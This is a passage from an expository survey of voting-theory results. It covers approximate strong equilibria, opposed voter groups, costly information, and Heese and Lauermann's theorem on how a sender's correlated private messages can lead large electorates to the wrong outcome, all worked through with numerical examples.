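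To prove that accurate strategies are stable, let q be the probability of a wrong outcome, and let all utilities be whole numbers from 0 to B. Suppose some group switches.

If the probability of a wrong outcome stays below (B + 1)q, the results before and after the switch rarely differ. Nobody's expected utility can then change by more than B(B + 2)q, which is very small when q is.

If the probability of a wrong outcome rises to (B + 1)q or more, contingent voters lose. A wrong outcome lowers each one's utility by at least 1 and at most B, so their expected loss from errors is at most Bq before the switch and at least (B + 1)q after it. They will therefore not join the group, which leaves only partisans. Partisans of one side can't gain by themselves, since they already vote for their favourite every time.

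The two sets of partisans can't usefully join forces either. Acceptance is worth more in H than in L, even to its partisans, and rejection is worth more in L. The partisans of acceptance would therefore give up a win in H only for more than one win in L, while the partisans of rejection would want the opposite rate of exchange. No deal suits both, apart from gains of the order of q. Putting the cases together, Han and colleagues show that the strategies are an approximate strong equilibrium with

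ε = 2B(B + 1) × (1 − accuracy)

The proof that inaccurate strategies are unstable needs a way of voting that always succeeds, so that contingent voters have something better to switch to. The recipe for mixed strategies in the previous section supplies one. Starting from an expected share exactly at the threshold, contingent voters accept less often after a low signal, by an amount x, and more often after a high one, by an amount y. The expected share rises in H and falls in L if

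P(high in H) × y > P(low in H) × x

P(high in L) × y < P(low in L) × x

where P(high in H) is the probability of a high signal in state H, and so on. The ratio y/x must therefore lie between P(low in H)/P(high in H) and P(low in L)/P(high in L). There is always room between these two, because high signals are more common in H. With the weaker signal in the 60 percent example, any ratio between 1/3 and 4 works, provided that x and y are small enough to leave valid probabilities. The excess in each state is then a positive number that does not depend on n, so accuracy tends to 1.

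If some other set of strategies is wrong with probability at least δ however large the electorate, the contingent voters can all switch to the one that passes the test, and each gains at least δ minus an amount that shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. In the 60 percent example, Han and colleagues give contingent voters a utility of 3 for acceptance and 1 for rejection in H, and 2 for acceptance and 8 for rejection in L. If these voters follow the weaker signal, a large electorate nearly always rejects, and each expects about 5.2. If they switch to the successful mixture, each expects almost 6, which is the maximum.

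Sincere partisans vote for their own side, so by the same theorem, sincere voting is reliable in a large electorate exactly when it is an approximate strong equilibrium.

### From the excess vote share to ε

Putting Hoeffding's bound on the probability of error, 2·exp(−2nf²), into the formula for ε, with f again the smaller of the two excess vote shares, gives

ε ≤ 4B(B + 1) × exp(−2nf²)

With B = 8, the factor in front is 288. If 2,000 people vote and the excess is 0.05, as it is when contingent voters follow the stronger signal, then 2nf² is 10. So ε is at most 288 × exp(−10), or about 0.013, where utility ranges from 0 to 8.

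| Voters | Upper bound on ε when f = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 23.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.013 |
| 4,000 | 0.0000006 |

The bound of 23.6 is useless because nobody can gain more than 8. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here, and with 2,000 voters, the ε calculated from the true error is below 10⁻¹⁷. For the mixture with the weaker signal, whose excess is 0.02, the formula guarantees the same 0.013 only once there are 12,500 voters.

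At the critical scale, ε can be small without shrinking as the electorate grows. When B = 8, an excess of 2.27/√n keeps ε below 0.01 for any electorate size, but ε tends to zero only if the strategies pass the test.

### Can millions of voters switch together?

For accurate strategies, it doesn't matter that millions of voters can't agree on a joint change of strategy. If no group of any size wants to deviate, then no small group does either.

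The objection is much more serious for the other half of the theorem, in which voters abandon strategies that fail. In the proof, all the contingent voters switch at once, though fewer would sometimes be enough. When contingent voters follow the weaker signal in the 60 percent example, acceptance falls 2.5 percentage points short in H, and each person who switches to always accepting adds a quarter of a vote on average. So a little over 10 percent of the electorate would have to switch, or more than 100,000 people in a country with a million voters. If everyone is voting to accept, no group smaller than about half the electorate can change the outcome.

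Han and colleagues assume that people cannot discuss their signals before voting, perhaps for lack of time. They can still agree on a plan in advance, and a political party could in principle recommend one. But the party would have to know how often signals mislead people in each state and how many partisans there are, and its supporters would have to follow odd-looking advice, such as voting to accept half the time after getting bad news. The theorem is therefore better evidence that voters would keep using a good strategy than that they would find one.

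### When one voter's right option is another's wrong one

In the 2023 model, everyone whose preference depends on the state wants the same thing. Deng and colleagues instead consider a community voting on a housing tax that may raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax if it raises rents and tenants want it if it lowers them, so the two groups disagree in both states. The full-information outcome is whatever the larger group would choose if it knew the tax's effect.

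Suppose the larger group wants acceptance in H and rejection in L. It would like its own votes to favour the correct option as heavily as possible in both states, since it can't tell which one it is in. Let M be the largest share of its votes that it can expect to give the correct option in both states at once. Deng and colleagues find that

M = P(low in L) ÷ (P(low in L) + P(low in H)) if P(high in H) + P(high in L) is at most 1

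M = P(high in H) ÷ (P(high in H) + P(high in L)) otherwise

In their example, high signals have probability 0.75 in H and 0.5 in L. If the larger group follows its signals, it gives the correct option 75 percent of its votes in H but 50 percent in L. It does better if its members reject after every low signal and accept after 80 percent of high ones. The correct option then gets 60 percent of the group's votes in either state, so M = 0.6.

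If the larger group makes up more than 1/(2M) (here five-sixths) of the electorate, the correct option wins in both states whatever the smaller group does. Above that threshold, approximate strong equilibria exist, and all of them lead to the full-information outcome with probability tending to 1.

At or below the threshold, there is no approximate strong equilibrium with a small ε, good or bad. If the correct option sometimes loses, a larger group with 60 percent of the electorate has a reason to switch, because two-thirds of its members can exactly offset the smaller group's votes while the remaining third vote so as to be right in both states. If the correct option almost always wins, the larger group's votes fall short of a majority on their own in at least one state, so the smaller group can win there by voting as a bloc for the other option. If the smaller group always accepts, the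 larger group responds by accepting less often, and then the smaller group does better to reject.

The threshold is low only when signals are accurate. If signals are right with probability r in either state, M equals r, so the larger group needs more than 62.5 percent of the electorate when r is 0.8 and more than 98 percent when r is 0.51. With the weak signals that voters acquire in Martinelli's model, nearly the whole electorate would have to want the same thing.

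Another voting procedure can lower the threshold a little when signals lean one way. In the procedure of Deng and colleagues, voters report their group, their signal and how common low signals must be to indicate L. The procedure infers the state from these reports and picks what the larger group wants in that state. Truthful reporting is an approximate strong equilibrium if the larger group's share of voters exceeds 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the difference between the probabilities of a high signal in the two states. In the example, this threshold is 80 percent instead of 83. Under mild assumptions, no procedure that treats all voters alike can achieve this with a lower threshold.

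### Groups of limited size

In *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) keep the two opposed groups but limit how many voters can change strategy together. They calculate a critical group size ξ*, as a fraction of the electorate, and show that approximate equilibria leading to the full-information outcome exist if and only if no group that large can coordinate.

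The table applies their formula to signals that are right with probability 0.8 in either state.

| Larger group's share of the electorate | Critical size ξ* | As a share of the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Above 62.5% | none: the outcome withstands groups of any size | |
| 60% | 30% | 75% |
| 55% | 16.5% | 37% |
| 51% | 15.3% | 31% |

In the last row, 51 percent of voters follow their signals. Half of the other 49 percent always accept and the other half always reject, so their votes cancel. In H, the expected vote for acceptance is 0.51 × 0.8 + 0.245 = 65.3 percent, which is 15.3 points more than required. To overturn this, 15.3 percent of the electorate, or about 153,000 people in a million, would have to switch from always accepting to always rejecting. If they can't organise on that scale, the bare majority gets the outcome it wants.

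When the larger group has 60 percent of the electorate, the best arrangement is instead for the whole smaller group always to accept and the larger group to accept after just under five-sixths of high signals. The expected share for acceptance is then 80 percent in H and slightly under 50 percent in L. The smaller group already casts all its votes for acceptance, so its only useful move is to withdraw votes, and it would need to withdraw votes equal to 30 percent of the electorate to bring the share in H down to half.

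When signals lean one way, the curve has more pieces. In the housing example, the critical size stays at one-sixth of the electorate while the larger group's share falls from five-sixths to two-thirds. As the two groups approach equal size, the critical size then declines towards Δ/4, and the last part of the decline is curved. Δ is 0.25 in this example, so the limit is about 6 percent.

The results assume a simple majority vote in a large electorate, two states, signals that are either high or low and are independent given the state, and two groups with directly opposed wishes. Han and colleagues also exclude dominated strategies, which are those that another strategy always matches and sometimes beats. For example, a strategy is excluded if a voter who wants acceptance in H sometimes accepts on a low signal and sometimes rejects on a high one.

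The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that voters will play it. Everyone voting to accept also involves no dominated strategies, and it withstands deviation by any group of less than half the electorate. Because the model limits the size of groups, it prevents a minority from overturning a good outcome, but also a majority from overturning a bad one.

Weak signals make even a good equilibrium fragile. With Martinelli's cost function x³, each of a million voters has competence 0.5015, so Δ is 0.003 and Δ/4 is 0.00075. In two almost equal groups with signals that weak, about 750 people switching together could eliminate the correct option's expected surplus.

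### Opposed voters who each decide alone

If nobody coordinates, ordinary equilibrium is again the natural concept. A narrow majority is then enough if news favouring a state always moves more voters toward that state's correct option than away from it, a condition that Bhattacharya (2013) added to the 1997 theorem in *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections*. The condition fails if, over some range of beliefs, more members of the smaller group than of the larger one change their minds. The wrong option then wins with high probability in some equilibria.

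Bhattacharya (2021), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections*, works out these equilibria for voters and options on a left-right line. Option Q is near the centre. Option P is to the left of Q in one state and to the right in the other, like a reform that could turn out to favour either side. Most voters are far enough to the right to want P when it is to the right of Q, and Q otherwise. Voters on the left want P only when it is to the left of Q, and those in the middle always want Q. In a large electorate there are three kinds of equilibrium. One leads to the full-information outcome, and in the other two Q wins in both states.

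In one of these, people vote for P only if they are near one of the two ends of the line and their signals favour their own side. Everyone more moderate votes for Q, the safe option. P's expected share is the same in both states and below one half, so a tie provides no information about the state and gives the moderates no reason to change their votes.

In the other, nearly everyone on the left votes for P and everyone on the right votes for Q, as if they all knew that P was the left-wing option. Because a few people on the left still follow their signals, a tie is much more likely when P is left-wing than when it isn't. Anyone who assumes their vote is pivotal therefore concludes that P is left-wing and votes accordingly.

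The right-hand majority could upset either result by switching together, using Deng and colleagues' method for cancelling the other votes, but none of them can do it alone. Bhattacharya regards this as a failure of coordination and thinks it may help explain why referendums so often favour the status quo. Australian voters, for instance, have passed only 8 of 44 proposed constitutional amendments. But proposals also fail because most people dislike them, and a pass rate isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

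### When the smaller group knows more

In all these models voters get their signals for free. If they have to pay, a minority can win even when preferences meet Bhattacharya's condition. In Heese's example, 60 percent of voters want A in state α and B in state β, and the other 40 percent want the opposite. The 60 percent have so little at stake that none of them pays for information, while the 40 percent have enough at stake to buy a perfect signal. The uninformed votes split evenly, so the minority's choice gets 30 + 40 = 70 percent in either state.

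This is an ordinary equilibrium for some range of prices. The vote is equally lopsided in both states, so the uninformed voters learn nothing from imagining a tie and are content to vote at random.

In the 2022 version of the model, where voters can buy as much accuracy as they like, Heese calculates the probability that the larger group gets its way among 31 voters. The cost of a signal is proportional to x², where x is its edge over a coin flip, and the larger group is twice the size of the smaller one. (The paper prints the larger group's share as 1/3, evidently a slip for 2/3.) The probability is 0.79 if members of the smaller group have nothing at stake, 0.5 if they have twice as much at stake per person as members of the larger group, and 0.21 if they have four times as much.

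For large electorates, Heese considers costs proportional to x^d with d above 3. There is then an equilibrium in which one group almost surely wins in both states, namely the group for which this product is larger:

number of members close to indifference × average of (stake)^(2/(d − 1))

Only voters close to indifference affect the result, because a weak signal can't change anyone else's vote. Voters with more at stake buy better signals, and buy them even when further from indifference. Each effect adds 1/(d − 1) to the exponent, making it 2/(d − 1). With d = 5 the exponent is 1/2, so if the two groups are otherwise alike, a minority outnumbered two to one wins once its members have more than four times as much at stake. As d rises, weak signals become cheaper, the exponent falls towards zero and group size matters more.

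If the minority's product is larger, no equilibrium reliably gives the majority what it wants in both states. Some members of the winning minority may not know they belong to a bloc, since each decides alone how much to learn.

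## 2019 to 2025: how added information can make the majority wrong

In Heese's models, a minority can win because its members know more than the majority. Someone without a vote can also make the wrong option win by giving voters more information. Heese and Lauermann first circulated this result in 2019 and published the final version in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025.

The model adds a sender, such as a company's management before a shareholder vote, to the two-state version of the 1997 theorem, in which every equilibrium where voters use the same strategy leads a large electorate to the full-information outcome. The sender learns the state and sends each voter a private message. Before learning the state, the sender commits to a probability for each pattern of messages in each state. Voters know these probabilities and reason correctly from them, so the sender can't simply lie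 to them.

The theorem lets the sender pick any winner for each state, even the wrong option in both. For every such choice, there are messages and an equilibrium in which the chosen option's probability of winning tends to 1 as the electorate grows.

### A sender who knows how everyone will vote

A simpler trick, which Heese and Lauermann adapt from Chan and colleagues, shows how this is possible. Suppose 101 people all want the right option, and the sender privately recommends a vote to each. In 99 cases out of 100, the sender recommends the wrong option to everybody. In the remaining case, the sender recommends the right option to 51 people, chosen at random, and the wrong one to the other 50.

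If everyone follows the recommendations, a vote decides the result only when it is one of those 51. People who suppose that their vote decides the result therefore conclude that their recommendation is correct and follow it, and the group chooses wrongly 99 percent of the time.

The sender has to know exactly how everyone will vote to arrange a split of 51 to 50. That is impossible in a large election where voters have private preferences and signals. Heese and Lauermann's messages work without such knowledge.

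### Messages that voters read in reverse

To make the wrong option win in both states, the sender uses three messages: one naming state α, one naming state β, and an empty one. In the normal case, which has probability 1 − ε, every voter receives a message naming the true state. In the faulty case, which has probability ε, each voter independently receives an empty message with probability 1 − ε² and a message naming the wrong state with probability ε². Heese and Lauermann set ε at about 2/n, where n is the number of voters.

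The earlier example has 10,001 voters, with 20 percent partisans for A, 30 percent partisans for B, and a prior probability of 0.1 for α, so ε is 0.0002. In the equilibrium that Heese and Lauermann construct, everyone except the partisans votes against the message, choosing B after an α message and A after a β message.

| State (right option) | Case | A's expected share | Standard deviations from an even split | Probability of a tie | Winner |
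|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (A) | Normal | 20% | 75 | about 10⁻⁹⁷¹ | B |
| β (B) | Normal | 70% | 44 | about 10⁻³⁸¹ | A |
| α (A) | Faulty | 53.7% | 7.5 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | A |
| β (B) | Faulty | 46.1% | 7.8 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | B |

If a voter gets an α message, either the state is α and the case is normal, or the state is β, the case is faulty and this voter is one of the very few with a wrong message. Before the voter thinks about ties, the odds are about 14 billion to 1 that the message is correct. But a tie is more than 10⁹⁵⁰ times as likely in the faulty β case as in the normal α case. A voter who assumes their vote will break a tie therefore becomes certain that the state is β, and votes for B unless they are a partisan for A. Voters with a β message become certain of α in the same way.

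This behaviour sustains itself because nearly all non-partisans vote the same way in the normal case. The vote is then lopsided, so a tie is evidence of the faulty case.

A much smaller difference in closeness would also have been enough. By the earlier tie formula, if both shares are fairly near one half, a vote z₂ standard deviations from even is about exp((z₁² − z₂²)/2) times as likely to be tied as one z₁ away. This ratio outweighs odds of 14 billion to 1 once z₁² exceeds z₂² by about 47. If z₂ = 7.8, which puts the expected share 3.9 percentage points from one half, then z₁ must be about 10.4, or 5.2 points from one half. The odds in favour of a message grow like n³, while the tie ratio grows exponentially in n, so any fixed difference in closeness outweighs those odds in a large enough electorate.

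The remaining step is to show that faulty cases always produce closer votes. Voters with an empty message know that almost everyone else has one too, so they are in nearly the same position as voters without a sender, and the 1997 theorem applies. They stay unsure of the state and split according to their own signals and preferences. In the normal case, all the non-partisans vote the same way, so the lead is as large as it can be.

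This is true for any prior, any accuracy of the voters' own signals and any spread of preferences that the theorem allows, so the sender can use the same messages without knowing any of these. The messages also work when A needs more or less than half the votes, as long as partisans alone can't decide the result. If some voters want the opposite of what others want, Heese and Lauermann require the vote to be closer without added information than it would be if everyone knew the state. They leave open whether a sender can still choose the winner when this condition fails.

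Under Heese and Lauermann's formula, usually no voters receive wrong messages, although they describe "a few" who do. With 10,001 voters, the expected number is 0.0004 in a faulty case, and a wrong message goes out in about one election in 12 million. The possibility of a wrong message is still enough to make all the non-partisans reverse their votes.

### A vote count that reveals the state

In this equilibrium the two √n tests give opposite answers. The right option's excess vote share is −30 percentage points in the normal α case and −20 points in the normal β case. √n times the excess therefore tends to minus infinity, and accuracy tends to zero. (Votes here are independent only once we fix both the state and the case, so we have to apply the 2023 test to each row of the table separately.)

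An observer who knows the equilibrium can still infer the state from the count. The closest two shares in the table from different states, 46.1 and 53.7 percent, are about 15 standard deviations apart. If A gets about 20 percent, the observer can conclude that A was the right choice.

The sender's messages usually widen the gap between A's expected vote shares in the two states from 7.6 to 50 percentage points, so the count reveals more about the state. This makes the equilibrium highly informative, unlike the low-information equilibrium in Heese's model of costly information. Together, the voters have more than enough information to choose correctly, but they act on what the information would imply if the vote were tied.

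### Why the messages must be private and correlated

A public message would not change the outcome, because it would only shift the voters' common prior, and the 1997 theorem holds for any prior short of certainty. If the message made the state certain, voters would choose the full-information outcome. Private messages that are independent given the state would also fail, because each would only add another signal. To change the outcome, the sender has to leave voters unsure about the quality of everyone's information at once.

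In *Social Media and Democracy*, Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022) consider public messages a suitable model of newspapers and television, and private messages a suitable model of social media, where a sender can choose what each person sees. Heese and Lauermann suggest that manipulators may do better by spreading doubt about the quality of news than by slanting all of it in one direction. They infer this from their model and do not test it on real campaigns.

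Private messages to a single voter are much less powerful. A lone voter acts on what they believe after reading the message, and those beliefs must average out to the prior across all possible messages. In a large election, people act instead on what they would believe if the vote were tied. Ties are so rare that those beliefs can be almost anything without noticeably changing the average.

### Small groups and sincere voters

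The method also works in groups the size of a jury. In one of Heese and Lauermann's examples, 11 nonpartisan people vote. State α has a prior probability of 1/3, and each voter has a signal that is right with probability 2/3. The sender wants A to win in both states, so only β messages need to be misleading. In 14 votes out of 15, everyone receives a message naming the true state. Otherwise the messages are empty, except that in α each person has a 1 in 225 chance of receiving a β message instead.

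Before considering ties, a voter with a β message should put the odds that it is correct at 6,300 to 1. But a tie among the other ten voters is at least two million times as likely in the faulty case, so the voter concludes that the state is α. A wins with probability above 93 percent, so the group is right at most 38 percent of the time. It would be right 67 percent of the time if it always chose B.

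Heese and Lauermann give another example in a 2021 version, with 15 voters who have no signals of their own. In this example, a sender can make A win with more than 80 percent probability.

Not every voter has to think about ties. In an example with 199 voters, 40 percent vote sincerely. The prior probability of α is 0.4, signals are right with probability 0.6, and the sender again wants A to win in both states. In the normal case, everyone gets the same message in both states, so it carries no information about which option is right. In the faulty case, voters get an empty message, except that in α each has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the usual message instead.

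A voter with the usual message who imagines a tie infers that the case is faulty. In a faulty case, only voters in α can have that message, so the voter chooses A. A's expected vote share is then at least 75 percent, and A wins about 99 percent of the time.

The 2021 version gives a rough limit on the number of sincere voters. With a prior of 1/3 for α, about a third of sincere voters choose A, while nearly all strategic voters do. If κ is the fraction of sincere voters, A has a majority when κ/3 + (1 − κ) exceeds 1/2, so κ must be below 3/4. Heese and Lauermann consider this roughly in line with published estimates. They cite Kawai and Watanabe, who put the share of strategic voters at 63 to 85 percent, and Esponda and Vespa, who put it at 20 to 50 percent. At the bottom of Esponda and Vespa's range, 80 percent of voters would be sincere, which is above the 3/4 limit.

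Making the wrong option win in both states is possible only with fewer sincere voters, because they believe their messages. In the example with 10,001 voters, suppose a fraction κ of the non-partisans are sincere. In the normal β case, A's share falls from 70 percent to 70 − 50κ percent, so B wins once κ exceeds 0.4. The actual limit on κ is slightly lower, because the vote in the normal β case must also be further from a tie than a vote in the faulty case.

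### Senders with little commitment or knowledge

The sender's promise to send faulty messages now and then might seem hard to believe, because a sender who wants the wrong option to win would always prefer to send the message for the normal case, which misleads voters. Heese and Lauermann therefore assume that the promise binds the sender only with probability χ, and that otherwise the sender does whatever works best.

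The plan still works if χ is greater than ε. A bound sender just has to produce the faulty case more often, with probability ε/χ, so that its overall probability remains ε. With 10,001 voters, a 0.02 percent chance of being bound is enough. Small groups require more commitment. In the example with 15 voters, χ has to exceed 2/7, or 29 percent. (The 2021 version prints the equivalent of 3/7, but its general formula gives 2/7.)

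The sender also does not have to know the state for certain. If the voters' signals are equally accurate in both states, the sender's own evidence only has to be at least as informative as two voters' signals combined. The sender can then make the winner depend on that evidence in any way the sender chooses.

### When voting is costly

If people can abstain, the original equilibrium no longer holds. Voters with an α or β message think the case is probably normal, and ties are extremely unlikely in the normal case, so these voters have less reason to turn out than voters with an empty message. As voters with an α or β message stay home, ties in the normal case become relatively more likely, so a tie is weaker evidence of the faulty case.

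Heese and Lauermann (2024), in *Persuasion in Elections when Voting is Costly*, find that the sender can still make the wrong option win with probability as close to 1 as desired if voters' own signals are weak enough or partisans are few enough. In the faulty case, a fixed share of voters now receives wrong messages, rather than almost none.

When partisans are rare, this works through the swing voter's curse. In the faulty case, voters with wrong messages vote against them and so choose correctly. Most voters with an empty message could only risk cancelling these correct votes, so they abstain. Turnout is therefore much lower in the faulty case, which makes a tie more likely there and again leads voters to reverse their messages. Heese and Lauermann suspect that the sender's power may be limited when there are many partisans and signals are accurate, but have not settled the question.

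### Will voters end up in this equilibrium?

The theorem guarantees only that some equilibrium gives the sender the chosen result. Heese and Lauermann prove that the same messages that can make the wrong option win in both states also allow an equilibrium with the full-information outcome, so the sender may fail if voters coordinate on that one.

They give reasons to expect the manipulated equilibrium. In the 2021 version, voters rely entirely on the sender. From almost any starting set of strategies, a large electorate gets close to the manipulated equilibrium after two rounds of voters responding optimally to one another. They also argue that voters who expect everyone else to vote sincerely would reverse their own α and β messages.

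In the example with 10,001 voters, that second argument holds only for β messages. If everyone votes sincerely, A gets 70 percent in the normal α case but only about 25 percent in the faulty β case, because α is unlikely to begin with. The vote is therefore closer to a tie in the normal case, so a voter with an α message would believe it.

The manipulated equilibrium is also vulnerable to groups of voters deviating together. All the non-partisans would gain if they agreed to believe their messages, so the equilibrium is not an approximate strong equilibrium in Han and colleagues' sense. But in the example, more than 30 percent of the electorate would have to switch together for A to win in state α.

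The mere existence of such an equilibrium matters to anyone trying to predict an election. Heese and Lauermann (2019) framed the first draft of *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Large Elections* around the outcomes that are possible when voters may know more than the model specifies. An analyst who can't rule out such extra information can't rule out any outcome, even if every voter is rational.

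The reasoning about ties is harder to believe. Heese and Lauermann acknowledge that they study an extreme case, in which voters respond perfectly to the closeness of the election. In the example, voters with an α message choose B because of what would follow if the case were faulty, their own message were wrong and the other votes were tied. The probability of all three is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷, so even a faint wish to vote for the option that looks better would outweigh this consideration.

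Shared swings in opinion would also weaken the inference. Suppose swings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points affect everyone, and the expected shares stay as they are in the table. A tie is then only about 50 million times as likely in the faulty β case as in the normal α case. That isn't enough to overcome the odds of 14 billion to 1 in favour of an α message, so voters would believe it. In a larger electorate those odds would be higher, while the tie ratio would hardly change.

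The sender could respond by making errors more common. If one case in a hundred were faulty, and each voter in such a case had a 1 percent chance of a wrong message, the odds in favour of an α message would be only 1,100 to 1. A tie would again outweigh those odds, and the sender would fail in about one election in a hundred.
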